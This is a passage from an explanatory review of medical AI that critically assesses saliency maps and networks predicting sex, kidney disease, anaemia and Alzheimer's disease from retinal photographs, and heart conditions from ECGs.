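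Betzler and colleagues also made saliency maps, using a version of the method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). Every example they published highlighted the optic disc and the area around it.

The later layers of an image network contain feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map and Aᵏᵢⱼ its value in row i and column j, and let y be the network's score for "male". Grad-CAM first calculates how much y would change if each value in the map rose slightly, then averages the results over the map's Z cells:

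αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The weight αₖ is positive if more of that pattern raises the "male" score and negative if it lowers it. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a network has one feature map for dark curved lines, with a weight of 2, and another for bright patches, with a weight of −1. A cell with values of 3 and 1 on these maps scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell with values of 0 and 4 scores −4, which is set to zero. Software then stretches the grid of scores over the photograph and colours it, highlighting the first cell.

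A map shows where a pattern is but not what it is, because the sum merges all the feature maps into one number per cell. A bright spot over the optic disc could come from the disc's colour, the sharpness of its rim, the angle of a vessel or all three. The grid is also coarse. In VGG networks, which Betzler and colleagues and Delavari and colleagues in Vancouver used, it is typically 14 cells by 14, so the disc covers only a few cells.

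To get sharper pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative contributions along the way. Both the Singapore and Vancouver teams used this combination, called Guided Grad-CAM.

### Testing saliency maps with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

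Plain Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, but Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. A second test compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, and again Grad-CAM passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), concludes that methods with this flaw cannot help users understand how a model behaves.

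Guided backpropagation produces pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without learning. The strongest edges in a fundus photograph are the rim of the optic disc and the blood vessels. A Guided Grad-CAM map could therefore highlight both even if the network had learned nothing about sex. The coarse Grad-CAM map used to make it may still indicate the right general area, but the crisp vessels in the final picture are weak evidence that the network uses them.

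Passing the test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map could still be misleading.

### Turning maps into hypotheses

In their four-phase method, Delavari and colleagues used saliency maps only to suggest hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs. If a misleading map suggested a wrong hypothesis, the later tests should reject it.

The researchers first trained a network to predict sex, using a development set of 3,146 photographs from a public collection and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. They excluded eyes with visible disease so that the network could not rely on conditions more common in one sex. The AUC was 0.658 on the public test photographs and 0.728 on those from Vancouver.

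Second, they looked for patterns in the saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. The team also altered photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their discs had sharper edges, while the "female" versions had fainter discs. The team used these pictures to write 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

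Third, they measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. The paper reports that nine differed significantly in the expected direction, but its table shows ten, one of which, vessel coverage in the macula, does not appear in the next phase. Fourth, they measured nine features again in another 400 photographs, and five were significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Feature | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Verified |
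|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels branch or end (more in men) | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Vessel branches (more in men) | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Brightness around the disc (darker in men) | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Total vessel length (greater in men) | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple side (greater in men) | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel coverage, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |
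| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |

Every effect shrank in the larger set, most by more than two-thirds. Effects found in small samples typically shrink this way, because only large differences reach significance and the largest are often partly due to chance. If the team had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have reported features with effect sizes of about 1, along with several spurious ones.

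The evidence for two of the five, vessel length and vessel coverage, is thin. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Using them is defensible because the team had predicted the directions. Judging by the effect sizes, though, neither measure would have reached significance in two-sided tests with the same correction.

The brightness result has the best support because it agrees with the Japanese findings. Green contributes most to brightness when software converts a photograph to grey, and women in Japan had greener retinas around the disc. But the conversion discarded the colours, so the Vancouver team could not have found a difference in colour. Their method can find only features that someone thinks of after looking at the pictures.

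### How much the five features explain

If the five features were independent, the squares of their effect sizes would add up:

0.299² + 0.272² + 0.243² + 0.206² + 0.194² = 0.3025

The square root is 0.55, so a model with all five features would have an AUC of Φ(0.55/√2), or 0.65. The fairest comparison is with the AUC of 0.728 that the study's own network achieved on photographs from Vancouver, because the 400 verification photographs came from the same hospital. On the public photographs, the network's AUC was 0.658, close to that of the five-feature model. Measured by squared effect size, the five features account for about 41% of the network's separation of the sexes on the Vancouver photographs, and about 4% of the separation achieved by the Google network, which had an AUC of 0.97.

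Even 0.65 is probably too high, because the features are not independent. Software computes the branches, the branching points and the total length from the same tracing of the vessels, so an eye with many branches also has many branching points. For two features with correlation ρ within each sex, the combined effect size D is given by

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²).

If branches and branching points had a correlation of 0.95, their combined effect size would be 0.30, no better than branching points alone. Treating all four vessel features as one and adding only brightness gives an AUC of about 0.61. Correlated features can sometimes add more than independent ones, but this is unlikely when the features are nearly duplicates.

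Even a similar AUC would not prove that the network used these features, because two models can perform equally well using different information. The direct test would be to remove the differences from the photographs, or adjust for them, and see whether the network performed worse.

### Training doctors to see the difference

The Vancouver team next tested whether people could learn the features. The 26 ophthalmologists, along with 31 people who had no experience of retinal photographs, first took the test of 100 pairs. They then watched a short presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs, seeing the right answer each time. Afterwards they judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

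With training, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.62% to 65.89% and the other participants' from 51.97% to 66.16%. Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, which people once thought required long experience. When researchers identified the distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices soon matched the professionals.

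The 65.89% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, which is about the most the five features could provide even if they were independent and measured exactly. People judging by eye cannot count hundreds of branches, so they may have also learned something else from the 50 practice pairs, such as a difference in colour. The training clearly worked, but the five features may not be the reason.

The result also looks better than the 54% in the earlier online quiz partly because choosing between two retinas is easier than classifying one. By the formulas used earlier, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

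### Sex differences in diabetic eyes

In 2025, Delavari and colleagues applied the first half of their method to diabetic eye disease, using the matched groups of men and women described earlier. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggested that women might be more prone to macular swelling and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels.

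Little evidence supports this hypothesis so far. The maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, and the study did not measure whether any kind of damage differed between the sexes. Grad-CAM also shows only evidence for the predicted class, so maps for men and women can differ even if the disease affects both in the same way.

The team argued that the pattern was new because their earlier maps of healthy eyes had looked alike for both sexes. But their 2023 paper cites a study by Ilanchezian and colleagues in which a network designed to be easier to interpret found most of its evidence for men in the disc and for women in the macula. That study was about predicting sex in general, not diabetes, so the 2025 maps may reflect ordinary sex differences.

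### Puberty, eye length and retinal thickness

In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the Japanese group looked for a physiological cause by photographing 109 schoolchildren every year and predicting their sex from 54 measurements. The AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. With so few children, the results at 8.5 and 9.5 are indistinguishable from chance. The later rise coincides with the start of puberty, which suggests that sex hormones may shape the retina, but the study did not measure hormones.

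Later evidence for the hormone theory is weak. The group now uses its model's score as a "fundus sex index", which runs from 0 for the most typically male retina to 1 for the most typically female. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* found that women aged 50 and over with more feminine retinas had more high blood pressure and diabetes, even though female hormones seem to protect against both. The paper suggests that women with high hormone levels lose more protection at menopause. But in an analysis that included age, smoking and both conditions, only sex was significantly related to the index.

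Body size does not seem to be the explanation either. Within each sex, Yamashita and colleagues found no correlation between the index and height, and only a weak one with eye length (about −0.12 in men and −0.13 in women). Men's eyes averaged 23.71 mm and women's 23.28 mm, an effect size of about 0.5. A network that measured eye length exactly would therefore get an AUC of only 0.64 from it.

The vessel differences have not held up well in other data. Delavari and colleagues found more branches and greater vessel length in men. *The German National Cohort*, with about 28,000 photographs, later found small sex differences and a slightly higher vessel density in women. These are different measurements, so both results could be right, but they do not support the simple account that men have more prominent vessels. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found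 no sex difference in the density of blood flow in the macula, and describes earlier studies as inconsistent.

The same paper did find that women's maculas are thinner, even after adjustment for the length of the eye. Farias, Salomão and colleagues (2023), in *Sex-related difference in the retinal structure of young adults*, used optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth, to measure thickness in 64 people. The innermost layer, made of nerve fibres, averaged 27.8 micrometres in men and 25.3 in women. The effect size is about 1.3, several times larger than for any feature verified in Vancouver, although such a small sample may exaggerate it. The paper also reports that its models predicted sex with over 90% accuracy, but the team resampled the data before dividing it, so the same eyes may have been in both the training and test sets.

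Networks also seem to predict sex better with depth information. Wong and colleagues report that Munk's team obtained an AUC of 0.80 with fundus photographs, 0.84 with single OCT cross-sections and 0.90 with full OCT volumes.

A fundus photograph does not show retinal thickness directly, though thickness may affect the retina's colour. The OCT studies found that women's retinas are thinner than men's in the macula, which conflicts with the first Japanese study's explanation that women's retinas are greener partly because they are thicker. However, the OCT studies did not measure the area around the disc, where the colour difference was clearest. UK Biobank took an OCT scan with each fundus photograph, so researchers could test whether a network's scores for sex correlate with retinal thickness in the same eye.

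## Kidney disease, anaemia and dementia from retinal photographs

Networks can also predict diseases elsewhere in the body from fundus photographs. This could be more useful than predicting sex, because doctors need blood or urine tests to find kidney disease and anaemia, and Alzheimer's disease is even harder to diagnose. Researchers have proposed a reason why each disease should show in the eye. The same damage to small vessels may affect both the retina and the kidneys, and anaemia makes blood paler. The retina is part of the central nervous system, so it may lose nerve cells when the brain does.

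### Kidney disease

Chronic kidney disease usually has no symptoms until it is advanced. Doctors detect it by calculating the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and by testing urine for albumin, a protein that healthy kidneys keep in the blood. An eGFR below 60 indicates disease.

In 2020, the Singapore Eye Research Institute published a network later named RetiKid. The team developed it with photographs of 5,188 people aged 40 and over and tested it on 1,297 others from the same study and on two outside groups, 3,735 people in Singapore and 1,538 in Beijing. They compared using the photograph with using the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, diabetes status and hypertension status.

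In *An AI system for the detection and incidence prediction of chronic kidney disease*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used 86,312 photographs from 43,156 people in China. They also counted people with albumin in their urine as having kidney disease. The patient data included age, sex, height, weight and blood pressure. The external groups were 8,059 people having health checks in Guangdong and 3,081 people whose retinas the team photographed with a smartphone attachment.

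| Test group | AUC, patient facts | AUC, photograph | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetiKid, same study | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| RetiKid, second Singapore study | 0.829 | 0.733 | 0.810 |
| RetiKid, Beijing | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.858 |
| Chinese network, same dataset | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.930 |
| Chinese network, Guangdong | 0.842 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Chinese network, smartphone | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.897 |

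RetiKid did poorly in external validation. In both outside groups, the photograph was less accurate than the five facts, and adding it to them lowered the AUC, though by amounts within the margin of error. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a 2026 review, reports that the combined model did best, but this was true only for patients from the original study. The facts also became less predictive, so a different mix of patients can explain some of the photograph's drop in AUC. But in the second Singapore study that drop was 0.178, compared with 0.087 for the facts, so the network had probably learned some patterns specific to its original patients or cameras.

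The Chinese network lost much less accuracy on outside patients, and its photographs gave more accurate predictions than the patient facts in every comparison. The photographs may have done better partly because the patient facts were less predictive. Zhang and colleagues do not include diabetes, which damages both the retina and the kidneys, in their examples of these facts.

Another problem is that the label depends partly on age. Laboratories calculate eGFR from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *Diagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease Using Retinal Imaging and Urine Dipstick Data*, a 2025 study with 58,284 people in its external test, used the CKD-EPI 2009 equation, according to Modern Retina (2025). That equation multiplies the result by 0.993 for each year of age, so a 70-year-old gets an eGFR 19% lower than a 40-year-old with the same creatinine (0.993³⁰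 = 0.81). As with blood pressure, a network could partly predict eGFR just by estimating age.

The results for early kidney disease largely avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues defined early disease as albumin in the urine with an eGFR of at least 60, and compared these patients with people who had a similar eGFR but no albumin. In Guangdong, the AUC was 0.800 for the patient facts, 0.829 for the photograph and 0.848 for both. The gain from adding the photograph to the facts is small, but the confidence intervals for the facts and the combined model do not overlap. The photographs also helped predict who would develop kidney disease later. In an outside group of 3,215 people, adding them raised the C-index, a version of the AUC for the timing of events, from 0.65 to 0.72.

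The usual explanation is shared damage to small vessels. *Investigation of associations between retinal microvascular parameters and albuminuria in UK Biobank* found that people with sparser retinal vessels had a greater risk of kidney disease. It also describes RetiKid as using sparse vessels, widened veins and signs of retinopathy. Zhang and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted places where vessels branch or where arteries and veins meet. They sometimes also highlighted bleeding or fatty deposits, which an ophthalmologist can see.

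Networks may predict kidney disease from vessel damage that is not specific to the kidneys. Diabetes and high blood pressure harm vessels throughout the body, so a network that detects their effects in the retina will find many people with kidney disease. Kang, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning–Based Detection of Early Renal Function Impairment Using Retinal Fundus Images*, reported an AUC of 0.81 in Taiwan. Results were better in patients with higher blood sugar, which fits the idea that the network detects diabetic damage.

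### Masking the vessels in people with diabetes

A study in which everyone has diabetes removes one of these cues, because the network can't do well just by detecting who has diabetes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of this kind, *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification*, with 11,011 photographs from 2,719 people with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Zhuhai, China. They trained three standard networks to predict kidney abnormality, poor blood sugar control and abnormalities in several organs.

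The AUCs for kidney abnormality were 0.503, 0.609 and 0.629, far lower than in the general population. The networks may have had too little training data, or much of the accuracy in earlier studies may have come from recognising age and diabetes. RetiKid's AUC was 0.889 among people with diabetes in its own study, which suggests that recognising diabetes does not by itself explain the earlier accuracy.

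The team then covered different parts of the test photographs and measured how much the predictions worsened. Covering the vessels lowered the kidney AUC from 0.665 to 0.610, the largest drop for any region, while covering the optic disc made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that vessels are the main source of the kidney signal.

The evidence for this is weak. Only 655 test photographs had a kidney label, and about 143 of those labels were abnormal. Each AUC is therefore uncertain by about ±0.05, which is as large as the drop. The uncertainty in the drop itself is somewhat smaller, because the same photographs were compared before and after masking. The AUC before masking, 0.665, also matches none of the three kidney AUCs in the paper's main results.

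The team did not retrain the network on masked photographs. Covering the vessels leaves a web of blank lines across the whole image, unlike anything in the training data, and this could have disrupted the predictions even if the vessels carried no special information. Covering an equal area with random lines would have tested this.

The heat maps also leave unclear which part of the retina carries the signal. For kidney abnormality, one network's maps highlighted the macula, while those from ResNet-50, the network the team chose for its main interpretability analysis, highlighted the optic disc. If the team also used ResNet-50 for the masking test, the network's maps highlighted a region it did not need.

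### Progress towards kidney screening

In 2021, *Detecting Chronic Kidney Disease and Diabetes from Retinal Fundus Photographs* noted that most health-screening networks still had no clinical validation. The following year, the Singapore National Eye Centre announced a project with the National Kidney Foundation to recruit high-risk patients for kidney screening. In a 2026 review, Huang and colleagues found that models for kidney complications of diabetes reached AUCs of up to about 0.87, but few studies checked whether performance differed between patient groups or cameras.

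RetiKid shows why those checks matter. Zhang and colleagues tested their network on Uighur patients in Kashgar and Portuguese patients in Macau, and report that it performed well. But its R² for eGFR was 0.33 with smartphone photographs, compared with 0.51 with photographs from the original cameras.

### Anaemia

People with anaemia have too little haemoglobin, the red pigment that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors have known since at least the 1890s that severe anaemia can change how the retina looks, but most patients have no visible signs there. In *Detecting Anemia from Retinal Fundus Images*, Mitani, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could still measure haemoglobin from retinal photographs.

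This Google team used 114,205 photographs from 57,163 people in UK Biobank, all of whom had given blood samples. They averaged the outputs of ten networks across both eyes and tested the result on 11,388 people. For comparison, they built a simple model from patient data, including age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, height and weight.

The AUC for anaemia was 0.73 with the patient facts alone, 0.87 with the photograph alone and 0.88 with both. For haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, which indicates at least moderate anaemia, the AUCs were 0.79, 0.95 and 0.95, based on 92 cases. The photograph therefore contains a lot of information missing from the patient facts. By contrast, the photograph added almost nothing to a few basic facts when the Google group predicted heart attacks and strokes.

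The comparison with existing non-invasive devices makes the error in measuring haemoglobin look more impressive than it is. The error averaged 0.63 g/dL with both the photograph and the patient facts, against an estimated 1.1 g/dL for the devices. But it averaged 0.73 g/dL with the patient facts alone, which would also beat the devices. Most UK Biobank volunteers have close to normal haemoglobin, so a guess near the average for their sex is rarely far off.

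If the network detected general ill health, the photograph should also help predict other measurements in the blood count. The table gives the R² for several of them.

| Blood measurement | Patient facts | Photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Haematocrit (share of blood made up of red cells) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Red cell count | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Average size of red cells | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
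| Platelet count | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| White cell count | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Adding the photograph improved predictions of haemoglobin and haematocrit the most, and did little or nothing for predictions of platelets, white cells or red cell size. Doctors use red cell size to tell types of anaemia apart, so Mitani and colleagues concluded that the network probably responds to the lack of haemoglobin itself and not to its cause.

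### Covering and blurring the photographs

Mitani and colleagues next tried to find out what the network was using. They covered part of every photograph, trained three new networks on the covered images, and averaged their AUCs on test photographs covered in the same way. They repeated this with larger and larger masks. Because they retrained the networks each time, a fall in the AUC reflected missing information.

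| Part covered | Share of the image covered before the AUC began to fall |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom | about 80% |
| Central circle | about 40% |
| Outer rim | about 40% |
| Horizontal stripe through the middle | about 20% |

A narrow stripe across the middle of the retina was therefore enough. Covering the stripe hides both the macula and the optic disc, while covering a central circle hides the macula but leaves the disc visible until the circle is large. Covering the stripe harmed the predictions more than covering the circle did, so the team concluded that the area around the disc was important.

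The geometry of the photographs supports them. In a typical photograph centred on the macula, the optic disc lies about two-thirds of the way from the centre to the edge. A circle growing from the centre would reach the disc after covering roughly a third of the image, as would a rim growing inward from the edge. In both experiments, the AUC began to fall shortly after that point.

The blurring experiment tested whether the network judged the paleness of the whole retina. If it did, blurring should make little difference, because it preserves the average colour. The team again trained new networks, this time on blurred photographs. With a moderate blur (a standard deviation of 8 pixels in an image 587 pixels wide), the AUC for moderate anaemia fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The team concluded that the network depended on fine detail.

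A blurred photograph may still reveal a patient's age and sex, and the patient facts alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Those facts could therefore account for most of the AUC of 0.83 that remained after blurring, in which case overall paleness contributed little.

However, the training method discouraged the networks from using overall colour. To make them more robust, the team randomly changed the brightness, hue and colour saturation of the training photographs, with saturation varying from about 56% to 127% of its original value. A network trained this way cannot rely on how red the whole image is, but it could still compare the colour of a vessel with that of the tissue beside it.

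Blood colour remains a good explanation because most retinal vessels are only a few pixels wide at this resolution, so blurring mixes the colour of the blood with its surroundings. The experiment suggests that a pale retina is not the whole explanation, but it cannot distinguish pale blood from a change in vessel shape. Training new networks on black-and-white photographs would help, because this would remove differences in hue but keep the shapes.

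The study had no external validation, and 91% of the test group were White. Pigment affects the colour of the retina, so performance in other populations is unknown. False alarms would also be common in general screening. At a cut-off that correctly cleared 80% of healthy people, the model identified 78.5% of those with anaemia from the photograph, but only about one in seven people flagged would have had it. Mitani and colleagues suggest starting with people with diabetes, who are more prone to anaemia and often already have retinal photographs taken.

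### Alzheimer's disease

The largest fundus study of Alzheimer's disease described here had far fewer patients. Cheung, Ran and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning model for detection of Alzheimer's disease based on retinal photographs*, combined 12,949 photographs from 11 studies in several countries, covering 648 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 3,240 without it. Their network used four photographs of each person, one centred on the disc and one on the macula of each eye. They developed it on six of the studies and tested it on the other five. Because the datasets differed, they added domain adaptation, which trains a network to use features common to all the datasets.

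The AUC was 0.93 in internal validation and between 0.73 and 0.91 in the other studies. The lowest AUC had a standard deviation of 0.24, so the network may have been little better than guessing in that study. The internal accuracy of 83.6% means little by itself, because a program that labelled everyone healthy would have been right for 83% of the people in the combined dataset.

These results are for the photographs alone and include no comparison with predictions from age and other patient characteristics. That comparison is essential because Alzheimer's disease becomes much more common with age, and networks can estimate age well from the retina. If the patients were even a few years older than the healthy people, part of the AUC could come from age.

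In three of the test studies, participants had PET scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The network separated people who had significant amyloid from those who didn't, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.86. This is a better test because it compares the predictions with a physical sign of the disease, but amyloid also becomes more common with age. The lowest result again had a standard deviation of 0.24. The network was also more accurate in people with eye disease (89.6%) than in those without it (71.7%), so it may have been using eye conditions that were more common in one group.

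The Chinese University of Hong Kong, where the project was based, attributes the predictions to changes in the retina's vessels and nerves. Independent evidence supports both. *Prognostic potentials of AI in ophthalmology* describes a study in which people with narrower retinal arteries were more likely to develop dementia later. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the retina's nerve fibres form the optic nerve, and that the layer of these fibres can thin in Alzheimer's disease.

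Neither link shows what this network used. High blood pressure also narrows the retinal arteries, and a fundus photograph does not measure the thickness of the nerve-fibre layer directly. Scans that show more of the retina may be more useful. *Early detection of dementia through retinal imaging* studied 1,671 people with OCT angiography, which maps blood flow in the smallest vessels. Its model had an AUC for early-onset Alzheimer's disease of 0.94 on internal data and 0.90 on external data. This supports the idea that the vessels carry a signal, but fundus photographs show few vessels that small.

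None of these models is accurate enough for general screening. Suppose 5% of a group of older people have Alzheimer's disease. At the 93% sensitivity and 82% specificity of Cheung's internal results, the network would flag about 218 of every 1,000 people, and only 47 of those flagged would have the disease. *Current Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Neuro-Ophthalmic Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes another fundus model with a specificity of only 69.6%. In late 2025, Ran, Ng and colleagues reported on a retinal model for older people who do not yet have dementia, the group in which early detection would matter most.

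### Why anaemia has the best explanation

Of the three conditions, anaemia affects the photograph most directly, because the camera records light reflected from the retina and its blood, and haemoglobin gives that blood its colour. Kidney disease is linked to the retina largely because diabetes, high blood pressure and age can damage both organs, so the link is hard to separate from those causes. Researchers have not yet shown that the signal for Alzheimer's disease in fundus photographs reflects more than age and eye disease.

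Photographs taken before and after a blood transfusion could help to show how the network detects anaemia. Mitani and colleagues point out that if the network measures the paleness of the retina, its estimate should change within minutes or hours of a change in haemoglobin. If it measures slow changes in the small vessels, the delay could be weeks or months.

Such a test would also cancel some of the network's error, because it would compare each photograph with an earlier one of the same patient. Among 342 people who had two visits, the network's errors at the two visits were correlated (0.38), so it tended to overestimate or underestimate the same people both times. But even a successful test would not define the feature as something another laboratory could measure, such as the colour of the blood in a particular vessel near the disc.

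## Atrial fibrillation and weak heart pumping from a normal-looking ECG

A retinal photograph can reveal heart disease only through its effects on the eye, but an ECG records the heart's electrical activity directly. Cardiologists have named and measured the parts of an ECG for more than a century, so researchers can check whether a hidden signal found by a network comes from features that already have names. In 2019 a team at the Mayo Clinic in the United States reported two networks that found such signals. One detected weak pumping, which doctors normally diagnose with an ultrasound scan. The other detected atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, from recordings in which the rhythm was normal.

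### One heartbeat on the ECG

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and shows the heart from 12 angles, called leads. Four of the leads are sums or differences of others, so only eight carry independent information. At 500 readings per second each, the eight leads give 40,000 numbers.

Each normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a cluster of cells in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The electrical signal spreads across both atria and produces a small bump on the ECG, the P wave. After a short delay, it moves quickly through the ventricles, the two lower chambers that do most of the pumping, and produces a tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex. A broader bump, the T wave, appears as the ventricles recover. Cardiologists measure the height and width of each wave and the gaps between them, such as the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the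 QRS complex.

In sinus rhythm, the sinus node triggers every beat, so a P wave comes before each QRS complex. In atrial fibrillation, disordered electrical activity makes the atria quiver. The P waves disappear and the beats become irregular. Blood can then pool in the atria and form clots, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. A doctor can easily recognise atrial fibrillation on an ECG taken during an episode, but episodes often come and go without symptoms, and a ten-second recording usually misses them.

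The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres and pumps out 72 has an ejection fraction of 60%, which is normal. Doctors usually measure the fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

### Low ejection fraction

In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia, Kapa and colleagues used paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo patients to train a network to identify an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. In 52,870 other patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. If 3% of the people screened had the condition, about one in six of those flagged would have it.

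Among patients whose hearts were not yet weak, those the network flagged later developed a low ejection fraction at 4.1 times the rate of those it did not flag (95% interval 3.3 to 5.0). The network may therefore detect damage to the heart muscle before the pumping weakens. It might also detect long-standing conditions that make later weakness more likely, such as a fault in the ventricles' electrical conduction. Either explanation would account for the higher rate, and the warning would be useful in both cases.

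### Atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm

The atrial fibrillation study, *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients* (Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019), used 649,931 sinus-rhythm ECGs from 180,922 patients. The team counted patients as positive if any of their Mayo ECGs showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related disorder. Negative patients had no such ECG and no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in their records. From each positive patient, the team used only sinus-rhythm ECGs recorded no earlier than 31 days before the first ECG that showed either disorder, assuming that the atria would have changed by then.

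The test set had 36,280 patients, of whom 3,051 were positive. The network achieved an AUC of 0.87 using a single ECG per patient, and 0.90 using the highest score from all of a patient's ECGs in the first month.

For most of the test patients, this network was detecting atrial fibrillation that had already appeared, although people often describe it as predicting the disorder. The median gap between the tested ECG and the first one showing atrial fibrillation was zero days, so at least half of the tested ECGs came from the same day or later. When the team tested only ECGs recorded after the disorder appeared, the AUC was 0.90. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, also found that their algorithm did especially well when they included ECGs from after the first episode.

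Atrial fibrillation alters the atria, and the network may be detecting those changes. But patients also start treatment once doctors find the condition, and some of the drugs change the ECG. The Mayo group had already shown that a network can detect levels of antiarrhythmic drugs from an ECG. Part of the signal could therefore come from treatment, just as chest drains help a network find collapsed lungs. The paper does not report a test on patients who were taking no such drugs. It also does not give an AUC for age and sex alone, although atrial fibrillation becomes much more common with age and networks can estimate age from an ECG.

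At the chosen cut-off, only about 26% of the flagged patients had known atrial fibrillation. Attia and colleagues suggested that some of the others had it undiagnosed, but unlike the ejection fraction study, theirs did not follow these patients to find out.

### Clinical trials and longer forecasts

The Mayo group tested that suggestion in BEAGLE, a trial of 1,003 people who had at least one risk factor for stroke but no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. The network used their earlier ECGs to sort them into high-risk and low-risk groups, and they wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of 633 high-risk people (7.6%) and 6 of 370 low-risk people (1.6%). Some apparent false positives therefore do have the disorder. Over 92% of the high-risk group had none during monitoring, though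 longer monitoring would probably have found more cases. Attia and colleagues note that after a stroke, up to 48 hours of monitoring finds atrial fibrillation in 2.4% to 13.9% of patients, while an implanted recorder finds it in 30% within three years.

*Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* notes that the trial was not randomised. The researchers compared the participants with similar people receiving usual care, and over about ten months doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk participants and 3.6% of their counterparts. Much of that difference comes from wearing a monitor. Comparing the high-risk and low-risk groups gives a better idea of what the network contributed, since monitoring raised diagnoses by 7 percentage points in the high-risk group but only 1.5 points in the low-risk group, from 0.9% to 2.4%. The high-risk group may also have been older, so the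 trial cannot show that the network found anything beyond age.

In the EAGLE trial, Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary-care teams either to receive the ejection fraction network's results or to work as usual. Among 22,641 adults who had an ECG, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the rest. *The Narrative Review* reports this as a 32% improvement, which amounts to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among patients the network flagged, the rates were 19.5% and 14.5%, so doctors were already finding many of these cases without its help. The trial did not measure whether patients lived longer or felt better.

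Similar models have since reached the market. Hakim, Lee and colleagues report in *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice* that a model for detecting low ejection fraction, which American regulators have cleared, had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0% in external validation.

Forecasting atrial fibrillation years ahead is harder than detecting it around the time of an episode, but it avoids the problem of treatment. Jabbour and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation using deep learning, clinical models, and polygenic scores*, used an ECG network to predict who would develop the disorder within five years. The network had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for CHARGE-AF, a clinical score that includes age, blood pressure and earlier heart disease, and 0.59 for a score based on genetic variants. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), in *Artificial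 Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, list AUCs between 0.73 and 0.78 for the network.

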